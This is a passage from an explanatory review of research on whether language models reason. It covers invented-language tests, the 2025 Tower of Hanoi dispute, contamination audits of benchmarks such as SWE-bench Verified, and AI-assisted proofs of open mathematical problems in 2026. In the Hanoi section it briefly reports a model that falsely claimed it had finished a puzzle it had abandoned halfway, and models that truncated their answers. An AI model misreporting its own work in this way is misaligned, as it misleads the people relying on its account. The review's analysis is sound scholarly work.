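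GPT-5's score is much higher than GPT-4's 38.6%, but the two numbers measure different things. Yang and colleagues broke each problem into causes and effects and gave the models a correct diagram of how these were connected. They then scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of correct items a model finds with the share of its items that are correct. Wu and colleagues designed the problems to compare performance in base nine and base ten, but Yang and colleagues give no base-ten score on the same scale, so their results cannot show whether GPT-5 still does worse in base nine.

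A tester could easily give a model new sums in both bases, under the same conditions as in the scrambled-alphabet test, and lengthen them until the model made mistakes in base ten. New sums would be better than the published ones, which may be in the training text of recent models.

### Following the rules of an invented language

Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, described the rules of made-up languages in ordinary English, without examples, and checked whether models could follow them. They chose rules that lead to very unusual text, so that a model relying on common sequences of words or letters would tend to get them wrong. They ran each rule 50 times on each of five systems: GPT-4o, the open model Qwen with and without its written reasoning, OLMo, and a version of Llama with no fine-tuning.

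The easiest rules were about stories. In one condition, the prompt listed rare pairs of letters but asked for a normal English story. In another, it presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. In the typical GPT-4o story, the listed pairs made up 0.2% of all letter pairs in the first condition and 57% in the second. Having the list in the prompt was therefore not enough to make GPT-4o use the pairs. Llama hardly used them in either condition, and the difference could have been due to chance.

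A second group of rules required the models to add an irrelevant verb next to each main verb and mark it with the ending "-qw". When also instructed to make the extra verb unrelated in meaning, all the models chose less closely related verbs, but some marked them more reliably than others.

The hardest rules were for translating between two invented languages. One marked the past, present and future with "-qw", "-jx" and "-kz", while the other used "-jx", "-kz" and "-qw". A model that copied the endings would change the tense of every sentence. The task combined about fifteen such rules, and all the models came closer to the right answer than random strings did. When Qwen wrote out its reasoning, it sometimes translated a passage exactly.

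An even harder task had about seventeen rules, and its answers were mostly numbers and punctuation marks and shared no characters with the prompt. On a scale from 0 to 1 for similarity to the right answer, Qwen with written reasoning typically scored 0.65, GPT-4o scored 0.06, and OLMo and Llama typically scored 0.

A model is very unlikely to produce an exact translation under fifteen rules by chance, so a few such translations are enough to refute the claim that no language model can do this. They are much weaker evidence about how often models follow unfamiliar rules. The models are also unlikely to have seen the answers. Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large collections of training text for 19 strings from their prompts and answers and found only one, in unrelated documents. But OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's training text, so the search can't rule out that GPT-4o had seen the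 answers.

The study is a preprint that covers the first part of a larger project. A copying error made some story prompts less varied than planned, and Zimmerman and colleagues intend to analyse corrected data later. They examined only what the models wrote, not their internal workings, and say they do not claim to have shown reasoning or humanlike understanding.

They do claim to have refuted the "strong stochastic parrot hypothesis", which they define as the view that superficial patterns, such as which words tend to occur together, can explain what models do. The exact translations are good evidence against that view, but neither they nor any other output would count against Bender and Koller's definition of meaning.

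Zimmerman and colleagues also extend their conclusion to pure language models. Llama, the only such model they tested, gave the weakest results. It changed its choice of verbs and beat random strings on the easier translation task, but not on the harder one. These results support some rule-following by a pure language model, but the exact translations came from Qwen, which had further training.

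## The 2025 dispute over puzzles of increasing size

When Mirzadeh and colleagues lengthened their phone-bill problem, scores fell faster with each added clause, but it was unclear how many steps each clause added. In June 2025, several of the same Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose solutions have a known length. It kept the rules of each puzzle fixed and added pieces until the models failed. Newspapers covered the paper as a warning about AI, and within days a rebuttal appeared, written with the help of a language model.

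### Four puzzles

The best known of the puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of discs with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the stack to the third peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move N discs, the solver moves the N − 1 smaller ones out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the smaller ones back on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so N discs take 2^N − 1 moves. Three discs take 7 moves and ten take 1,023.

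| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves | Size at which models mostly failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move N discs to another peg | 2^N − 1 | About 8 discs (255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers in a row with one gap | (n + 1)² − 1 | About 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Ferry actors and their agents; no actor may be with another agent unless their own is there | 11 for three pairs | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
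| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks, moving only the top ones | Roughly in step with the number of blocks | By 30 blocks |

Shojaee and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its extended reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and its non-reasoning counterpart V3, and OpenAI's o3-mini. They ran 25 attempts at each puzzle size and let the Claude and DeepSeek models write up to 64,000 tokens. A program checked every move and counted an attempt as a failure if any move was illegal.

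The results fell into three regimes. On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, both kinds scored close to zero. As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought until about the size at which they began to fail, and then shorter ones, although they had plenty of tokens left.

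Shojaee and colleagues also tried including a procedure for solving the puzzle in the prompt. They expected this to help, since following a method should take less work than finding one, but the models failed at about the same sizes as before. The Checker Jumping result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the procedure tries each forward move and backs out of dead ends, which leaves the solver with most of the work. The Hanoi result is stronger evidence, because that procedure determines every move.

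### A reply written largely by Claude

The best-known rebuttal is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), dated 10 June. Alex Lawsen had the idea and ran the experiments, and Anthropic's Claude Opus did most of the writing. Lawsen says in a footnote that he would have listed Claude as first author if the preprint server's rules had allowed it. He found the reply's best objection himself, and a human reader of the draft suggested an assumption that Lawsen later had to withdraw. The reference list gives Apple's paper the identifying number of the paper that introduced DeepSeek-R1. Other researchers have still treated the reply as the leading defence of the models.

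Lawsen argued that models failed on large Hanoi puzzles because they reached their output limit. His first version assumed that a model writes out the complete list of moves at every reasoning step, so a limit of 64,000 tokens would stop it at 6 or 7 discs, close to where the models failed. Readers pointed out that models don't write this way. A single list takes about ten tokens per move, so 12 discs need about 41,000 tokens and fit within the limit. The models failed at 8 discs, which need about 2,600 tokens.

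Lawsen accepted this correction and argued instead that models cut their answers short before they reach the limit. He quoted one that wrote, "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". If he is right, their lists should be incomplete but correct up to the point where they stop, and some failures may be of this kind. But Shojaee and colleagues found wrong moves early in the lists. *BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example from a small Qwen model, which made 22 correct moves on a 7-disc puzzle and then tried to put disc 5 on top of disc 3. The model stopped at move 63 of the required 127 and stated that all the discs had reached the last peg.

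Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the explanation more directly. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the last one had reached. The model still failed consistently from about 8 discs. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, beginning to struggle at 4 discs and often making legal moves back and forth without getting closer to the goal. Because no single answer was long, limits on output length can't be the main cause of these failures.

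Lawsen also objected to the Blocks World prompt, which required the shortest solution even though the checking program accepted any valid one. Finding the shortest solution is much harder than finding a valid one. The revised version of Apple's paper removes this requirement from the prompt.

### River crossings with no solution

Lawsen's best objection is that some of the river puzzles had no solution. If the boat holds three people, six or more pairs cannot get across under the rules. Shojaee and colleagues had used a three-person boat for these sizes and counted every attempt as a failure. They dropped puzzles with six or more pairs from their revised paper, though they attribute this to a shift in the "puzzle dynamics" rather than a mistake. They add that the models already failed with three pairs, which can be solved.

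Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable river crossings, with ten attempts at each. Gemini had little trouble with a two-person boat, which can carry at most three pairs across, so not all reasoning models of 2025 had the three-pair failure that Apple reported. The hardest puzzles for Gemini had four or five pairs and a three-person boat.

With a four-person boat, Gemini solved puzzles of up to 100 pairs. These puzzles are long but easy, because two pairs can cross, one pair can bring the boat back to fetch another, and so on, without separating anyone from their agent. For 100 pairs this takes 197 crossings. With five pairs and a three-person boat, few sequences work, and the solver has to search for one. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how much reasoning a puzzle needs.

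### A program instead of a list

Lawsen also asked several models for a short computer program that would print the solution for 15 discs, which takes 32,767 moves. He reports "very high accuracy" for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5, but says he ran too few trials for a reliable figure.

The standard Hanoi program is a textbook exercise, so a model could have written it from memory. Lawsen's test shows that these models can produce the method as a program, which is enough for someone who only needs the puzzle solved. Apple's test measures whether they can carry out the method themselves, without running a program, for hundreds of moves.

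Shojaee and colleagues refused to allow tools. They compare a model with tools to a student who wants to use software in an integration exam, and they cite Searle's Chinese Room to argue that using a tool well doesn't require understanding. But Searle's argument applies just as well to a list of moves that a model writes without tools, so anyone who accepts it can't treat a correct list as evidence of understanding either.

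### How rare slips make a cliff

Suppose that a model knows the method and gets each move right with probability p, whatever happened on the other moves. It then solves the N-disc puzzle with probability

p^(2^N − 1)

If p is 0.99932, or about one error in 1,470 moves, the model succeeds about 84% of the time with 8 discs, 50% with 10 and 6% with 12. Each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves, so the success rate is roughly the square of the rate with one disc fewer. Accuracy therefore falls steeply as discs are added, even though the error rate per move stays the same. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has used similar reasoning to argue against language models in general.

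DeepSeek-R1's results on Hanoi are consistent with this. It solved 18.2% of the 8-disc puzzles and none of the 9-disc ones. Squaring 18.2% gives about 3%, and a model with a 3% chance of success would fail all 25 attempts almost half the time. Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out random slips by making R1 always choose the likeliest token, and found that it already failed at 8 discs. But there is only one 8-disc puzzle, and a model run this way writes nearly the same answer every time, so 25 attempts provide little more evidence than one.

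Independent slips are probably too simple an account, though. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that a formula of this kind fits their measurements poorly. They suggest that small errors in how a model picks out the relevant earlier tokens build up over a long text, until they tip it into a wrong choice. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number of directions in which an error can go. With two directions it reduces to

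accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r c²))

where c is the length of the task. The table compares the two formulas, with r set to give 50% at 10 discs, on the assumption that c is the number of moves.

| Discs | Moves | Independent slips | Errors that build up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| 8 | 255 | 84% | Over 99.9% |
| 9 | 511 | 71% | 94% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 50% | 50% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 25% | 16% |
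| 12 | 4,095 | 6% | 4% |

Under the second account, the drop is even steeper, and again the model doesn't change how it approaches the puzzle. A sudden collapse therefore can't show whether a model was following a rule or matching patterns.

Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula with about 200,000 prompts on eight tasks, using DeepSeek-R1 and two Gemini models. (Netrapalli works for Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini.) In the Hanoi task they shuffled the disc labels, so that a memorised list of moves would be useless, and asked for only the first part of a 10-disc solution. They also supplied a rule for which disc to move, based on the position of the last 1 in the move's number when written in binary. Move 12, for example, is 1100, whose last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disc moves. Accuracy still collapsed as they asked for more moves.

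Like Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, Raju and Netrapalli found that supplying a method doesn't prevent the collapse, but they drew the opposite conclusion. Shojaee and colleagues count carrying out steps reliably as part of reasoning, so they think the models failed at reasoning. Raju and Netrapalli think that a model with such a simple rule has no reasoning left to do, so it must be making mistakes in carrying out the rule. The disagreement is partly about what "reasoning" means, and more Hanoi scores would not resolve it.

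The formula fitted most of the tasks but failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model was switching between methods as the numbers got longer. When they made it follow a single method, the formula fitted. Lakatos approved of this kind of revision, because the new explanation had a consequence that could have turned out false.

### Where the first mistake comes

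Shojaee and colleagues point out that models go wrong long before the end. On a 10-disc puzzle, the first error typically came around move 100 of 1,023. This is good evidence that a limit on output length didn't cause the failures, but a constant error rate would produce the same result. A model that averages one error per hundred moves will make its first at about move 100 on average, whether the full list has a thousand moves or a million.

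The detailed results fit a constant error rate per move less well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 5-disc puzzles, which take 31 moves, almost every time. With 8 discs, its first error typically came around move 40 or 50. At the error rate this implies, it would have failed about half of its 5-disc attempts, so it must have made more errors per move on the larger puzzle. One possible reason is that it worked out and checked the moves for the smaller puzzle but wrote out the moves for the larger one without doing so.

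If a model had memorised solutions instead of learning the method, its errors should cluster at particular moves. The solution for any larger number of discs begins with the 5-disc solution, sometimes with two pegs swapped. A model that remembered only the 5-disc solution would tend to go wrong at move 32, when the sixth disc first moves, and one that remembered the 6-disc solution would tend to go wrong at move 64. A tester could count how many first errors fall on exactly these moves. The average move at which the first error occurs can't show this. *LEAD* (2026) also requires the model to write down the arrangement of the discs after every move, which lets the tester separate badly chosen moves from good ones that the model recorded wrongly.

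Rare slips can't easily explain errors on short puzzles. R1's 18.2% success rate on the 8-disc Tower of Hanoi implies an error on about 0.7% of moves. At that rate, a model would complete the 11-move river crossing with three pairs 93% of the time, yet the models in Apple's study mostly failed it, sometimes as early as the fourth move. River moves are harder to check than Hanoi moves, but a gap this large suggests that the models had trouble applying the rules.

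Shojaee and colleagues print part of an attempt by Claude 3.7 Sonnet at a river-crossing puzzle with only two pairs. Claude rejected several legal crossings, missed a real violation and then gave a wrong answer. Apple's instructions had included a correct solution to the two-pair puzzle as an example of the answer format, so copying that solution would have given a correct answer.

### A million moves without a mistake

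*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, November 2025) reported a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without reasoning training.

They made a separate call to the model for each move. The prompt contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model had to give the next move and the new position. Software then passed that position to the next call. For every move, the software collected several answers and accepted one only when it was three votes ahead of any other. It threw away answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because these were more often wrong.

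If each vote is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right answer wins by a lead of k votes with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Meyerson and colleagues found error rates of around one in a thousand for answers of normal length. If each answer is right 99.9% of the time and the winning move must lead by three votes, the vote picks a wrong move about once in a billion times, and all million moves in the puzzle are correct about 99.9% of the time. Without voting, the chance of getting all million right would be less than 1 in 10^400.

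Voting works only if the model makes different mistakes on separate calls. In a trial of 10,000 random moves, run twice, the model got no move wrong both times. During the full puzzle, though, one move needed 18 rounds of voting. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had also divided the puzzle into short requests, but their set-up did not correct wrong moves, so one error could still ruin the attempt.

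Meyerson and colleagues found that the error rate per move hardly changed as they added discs. This is evidence that a larger puzzle does not make each move harder for a model, provided the model is given the current position afresh each time. The model was also probably not recalling positions, because 20 discs can be arranged on three pegs in about 3.5 billion ways, few of which anyone would have written down.

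The experiment is weaker evidence about whether the model could solve the puzzle alone, because Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, and the software tracked the position and counted the votes. They distinguish "insights", such as finding a strategy, from "execution", and say they tested only execution. They leave the question of whether models reason to philosophers.

### Newer models and the verdicts

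In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six later models on nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping and River Crossing. The models, among them GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2, still did well on small puzzles, but their performance fell sharply as the puzzles grew, often by more than 50%. Longer chains of thought didn't reliably help, and improvement on one kind of puzzle didn't carry over to others. Developers have released stronger models since, so these results may not describe the best systems of autumn 2026.

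Utsho and colleagues did write beforehand that a model that really followed an algorithm should get worse gradually, while one that matched patterns should collapse abruptly. But according to the compounding formula in their own paper, a model that follows the rule with occasional slips should also collapse sharply. They define the collapse threshold as the size at which accuracy falls most steeply, and every falling curve has such a point. For a model that gets 99.932% of moves right, the threshold is between 10 and 11 discs.

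Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of language models, responded to Apple's paper in *The Guardian* under the headline "When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do". A child can move a few discs between pegs when she can see the pegs and take back a bad move. The studies did not test whether children or adults could write down 255 moves without a mistake.

Neither Shojaee and colleagues nor Lawsen named a result that would have counted against their own conclusion. Shojaee and colleagues expected that giving the models a procedure to follow would help. If it had helped, the weakness would have been in finding a method. When it did not help, they concluded that the models were also weak at carrying one out. Lawsen kept his conclusion after giving up the calculation he had first based it on.

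Those who think that models know the method but make occasional slips can devise a better test, because they can calculate the scores they expect in advance. If slips are independent and equally common per move at every size, a model that solves 71% of 9-disc puzzles should solve about half of the 10-disc ones and a quarter of the 11-disc ones. A score of 5% at 10 discs would refute that version of their view.

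## The reply that the answer was in the training data

A model that prints the standard Tower of Hanoi program may have memorized it from its training data. People raise the same objection to models' exam scores, bug fixes and mathematical proofs. The objection is worth considering because it is sometimes true and researchers can check it. They call the problem contamination, which means that test questions, answers or close variants appear in a model's training text.

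### Searching the text

The most direct check is to search the training text itself. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for models whose training data is public. According to a survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the tool starts at each word of a model's output and finds the longest run of tokens that also appears verbatim in the training text. It then discards any run that lies inside a longer one. The index of the training text is sorted, like a dictionary, so a lookup among a trillion entries takes only about 40 comparisons.

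In the survey's example, a model writes a short biography of Celine Dion, and the matches with existing text include "Her career took off when she won the 1988". The model did not necessarily copy those words, since anyone who writes accurately about Dion will reuse some common phrases.

Exact matching can also miss real copies. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables and functions. The tool did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which seldom contain a changed name. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranks in the results. Each new name broke a long match into short pieces that many other programs share.

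### New questions in an old style

Outsiders can't search the unpublished training text of most leading models, but they can write new questions that resemble the old ones. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes GSM1k, a set of about 1,000 school maths problems commissioned to match GSM8K, the set that Mirzadeh and colleagues turned into templates. Accuracy on GSM1k was up to 8% lower. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of GSM8K questions tended to have larger gaps (a rank correlation of about 0.6), as one would expect if they had seen those questions in training.

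The gap also limits how much recall can explain. Suppose a model scores 80% on the old questions and 72% on equally hard new ones. Recall then added 8 points to the score on the old questions. It can't explain the 72% on the new ones, unless "recall" is redefined to include knowing how to solve that type of problem.

Contamination also varies by model. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) compared logic errors on GSM8K questions with those on slightly altered versions. The gap was 6% for Google's small Gemma 2 2B and about 1% for GPT-4o, while two other small models did 2% better on the altered questions. Gaps of one or two points in either direction may therefore not be meaningful.

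A stricter method is to use questions whose answers nobody has published. For First Proof, mathematicians contributed problems from their own research and kept the proofs to themselves. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that the organisers ran four AI systems on ten such problems in the second round. Thirty expert referees judged the 39 submissions without knowing who had written them, and gave at least one passing grade on 7 of the 10 problems. The drawback is that experts must find new problems for each round and grade every proof by hand.

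### A coding test that leaked

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from real bug reports in 12 public Python projects. The model gets the report and the code as it was before the repair, and has to write a change that passes tests it cannot see. Since the repairs are public, many were probably in the training text.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4%, or about 82 tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a function name that the task description never mentioned. In 18.8%, they checked for features the description left out, and another 5.1% had other faults.

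These flaws made it possible to detect recall, because a model that had never seen the repair was very unlikely to guess the missing name. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new parameter called "edit_only", and the model's chain of thought included a statement that a parameter of that name had appeared in about that version of the software.

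OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models over 15 turns per task to see what they had memorized. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the human-written repair, or exact details of the task, in some cases. Gemini did so when given only the task's ID. Because GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them, OpenAI used another model to check for hints and had people read the worst cases.

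The audit shows that the models had seen some of the answers, but not how much of the best score, then 80.9%, came from recall. The faulty tests also lowered scores by rejecting correct work. If all 82 flawed tasks were impossible without inside knowledge, a model without it could not have scored above about 84%.

OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where the same questioning turned up fewer and milder cases. It later estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are also broken.

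### Ten solutions that already existed

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In October 2025, Kevin Weil of OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Weil's colleague Mark Sellke had said only that the problems were "listed as open". Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers that solved the problems, and "open" on Bloom's site meant that he didn't know of a solution.

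Weil deleted the post. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing", according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. According to the same article, the mathematician Terence Tao sees this kind of literature search as AI's most immediate use in mathematics.

The critics were right here, and in a stronger form than usual, because the complete solutions were in papers that anyone could look up. It made no difference whether GPT-5 had also been trained on those papers.

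### Problems that were open in August 2026

Bloom then helped to build a test that would avoid this mistake. From the 652 unsolved problems on his site, he chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and that he thought most interesting and difficult. Many had attracted decades of attention, so an overlooked solution is less likely than it was for the obscure problems of 2025.

Adamczewski, who works at the research organisation Epoch AI, and Bloom gave each model one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and a limit of 72 hours. The models had no internet access, only a collection of mathematics papers dated up to 2022. To succeed, a model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. A separate program confirmed that the model had proved exactly the required statement without adding any assumptions.

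A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 conjectures, and four other models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five: numbers 1, 74, 126, 548 and 571 on Bloom's list. Epoch AI spent over $220,000 on all the attempts, and 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures produced no solutions.

No solution to any of the 68 problems was known, so Astra had none to memorise. The variety in its answers makes an undiscovered source even less likely. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think that Astra's four proofs of problem 126 contain three distinct arguments, and that its six disproofs of problem 74 contain another three. A model recalling one lost paper would probably have repeated the same argument.

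Recalling expert opinion would also have misled the model on number 74. The problem concerns how many colours are needed for a network of points joined by lines, so that joined points always differ in colour. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that a network could need infinitely many colours even if every finite piece of it could very nearly be coloured with two. Astra proved that if the pieces are close enough to being two-colourable, three colours are always enough.

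These results still allow a weaker form of the reply. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem may fall to "a small tweak of existing methods" that everyone had missed. Bloom says that many Erdős problems that AI systems solved earlier were obscure and needed only simple changes to known techniques. He makes exceptions for three, including the unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model disproved in May 2026. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes that solutions will leak into training data from now on. Testers will have to leave out any problem solved before a new model's training ended.

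### Which of the autumn's proofs have held up

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, written by a model it had not made public. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised Lean versions of "many of the proofs". Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 42% have a complete Lean certificate. They also report that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems and claimed to have fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 6% of those posed.

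Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day and repaired 14 others. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still put the certified share at about 42%. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some to contain possibly serious errors.

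A Lean certificate shows only that the formal statement has been proved. If that statement is easier than the original problem, the proof doesn't settle the original. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that all the formal statements in OpenAI's release matched the original problems.

They were more confident about a result on the Riemann zeta function. The places where this function equals zero determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. OpenAI's manuscript proves that none of these zeros has a real part above 7/8. The formal statement is only nine lines long and uses a standard definition, and someone outside the company repeated the check.

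A much stronger theorem followed six weeks later. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the zeros in question have a real part of exactly 1/2. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude, in 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, its standard mathematics library, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proved Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof.

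The theorem also confirms the October result for the zeta function, since zeros at 1/2 are not above 7/8. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

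Nobody could have copied a finished proof of a hypothesis that had been open for 167 years. But this wasn't a controlled test of a model. Alpöge had worked with Claude for months, and although he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", outsiders can't tell which ideas were his.

Two other results concern problems that carry the same Clay Institute prize. In September, OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the written paper, though Hansen thinks the Lean version solves the problem. In October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning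 fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists convened by OpenAI checked the formal statement and said on 10 November that they were satisfied.

The table gives the position in late November 2026, except where it names an earlier month.

| Result | Who has checked it | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Five Erdős problems | Epoch AI, in Lean | How new the ideas are |
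| No zeta zeros above 7/8 | OpenAI in Lean; an outsider repeated the check | How new the method is |
| Riemann hypothesis | Lean and Mathlib communities; Sutherland | The Clay Institute's acceptance |
| Navier–Stokes | OpenAI in Lean; Hansen's team compared the code with the paper | Why the two differ |
| Yang–Mills, existence only | Five physicists convened by OpenAI, relying on Lean | The written proof is unpublished |
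| Hodge conjecture, a special case | Nobody outside OpenAI | Whether the proof is right |
| Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions | Nobody, as of October | It rests on two unconfirmed results from the same release |
| The other certified manuscripts, within the 42% | OpenAI, in Lean | Whether the formal statements match the problems, as of October |
| Uncertified manuscripts | No full formal check | Correctness |

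The entry on the Hodge conjecture, a central problem in geometry, is based on 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. In it, the number theorist Dongryul Kim doubts that anyone understands the proof yet.

### How the reply loses its limits

Lean can show that a proof is correct, but not that it is original. A critic can therefore accept every check in the table and still say that something similar was in the training data.

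In a sense this reply is always true. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London called the proof of the Riemann hypothesis largely a victory of human mathematics, because it builds on structures that people created. She was making a fair point about credit. But building on earlier work would not show a limit on what models can do, since every mathematician does it too.

Sometimes the similarity is much more specific. The Yang–Mills proof extends techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten believes that "ten Balabans" would have finished the job by the 1990s. He adds that the other half of the problem, the mass gap, has no such starting point, and he guesses that a solution is "pretty far off". Someone who thinks that models can only extend existing research programmes could forecast that no AI system will prove the mass gap before a given date. They would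 also have to say now which published work would count as a starting point, because otherwise they could always find one after a proof appeared.

Tao describes contamination as a spectrum. At one end, the model reproduces a solution from the literature. Towards the other, it combines known results in ways that can amount to legitimate research. Critics who don't say where on this spectrum they draw the line can move it after each success. Counting only exact wording as a match would miss cases like the renamed code, while counting any shared topic would include far too much. Critics have more need of a precise standard given Ruis and colleagues' evidence that models learn methods from worked examples, as students do.

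When a model's training text is secret, a critic can suppose that it contains the answer and the company can claim that it doesn't, and neither has to show evidence. Private material adds to the uncertainty. Infobae reports that Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem, accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas. OpenAI denied it, and outsiders can't search the training text to check.

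### A claim about Erdős's first problem

A usable version of the reply needs a measure of similarity, a corpus or a date, and a result that would refute it. Question 1 on Bloom's list is a good test case because it is simple and its history is well known.

Erdős asked how small the largest number can be in a set of n whole numbers if different selections from the set always have different totals. The sets 1, 2, 4, 8 and 3, 5, 6, 7 both have this property. He conjectured that the largest number is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The ratio of the largest number to 2ⁿ is 8/16, or 0.5, for the first set and 7/16, or about 0.44, for the second. The best earlier construction, by the mathematician Tom Bohman, had brought this ratio down to 0.22002. Astra proved that it can be as small as one likes if n is large enough, so the conjecture is false.

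If "the answer" means this theorem, the reply is wrong on present evidence, because nobody has produced an earlier proof. A critic who suspects that the method was already known could put it this way:

*Some document dated before 1 August 2026 contains the main construction in Astra's disproof, or a statement from which the theorem follows in one page of routine argument.*

The construction uses a series of matrices (square tables of fractions) whose determinants, a number calculated from each table, shrink towards zero. Bloom has published a detailed sketch that recasts it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points, so specialists know what to look for. For example, three specialists could search for six months and decide by majority whether a document qualifies. If they found none, the critic would give up the claim for this problem. Someone who thinks the document is private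 would have to find the person who wrote it.

The specialists should also apply the same standard to ten recent solutions of Erdős problems by people, without knowing which proofs came from a machine. If nine of the ten human proofs have a precursor of this kind, we learn little about models from finding one for Astra's. If only two of the ten do, and all five of Astra's solutions do, the critic has found a real difference between Astra and people. At the human rate, the chance that all five would have a precursor is about 1 in 3,000.

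OpenAI could also search its own training text for the documents closest to each of Astra's solutions and publish them, which nobody else can do. It would have to choose the measure of closeness before searching.

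## Looking inside models for a representation of the world

Searching all of a model's training text could only show where an answer might have come from. To learn how the model produced the answer, researchers have to examine the model while it runs. This also lets them test the claim in the 2021 "stochastic parrots" paper that a language model's text is not grounded in "any model of the world".

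A world model here means an internal record of the situation a text describes, which a language model uses to produce its output. Anyone who claims that a language model has one must show both that the record exists and that the language model uses it.

### What a probe can show

As a language model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small program that researchers train to read a particular fact from these numbers. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Researchers choose the weights using examples where they know the fact, then test the probe on new examples.

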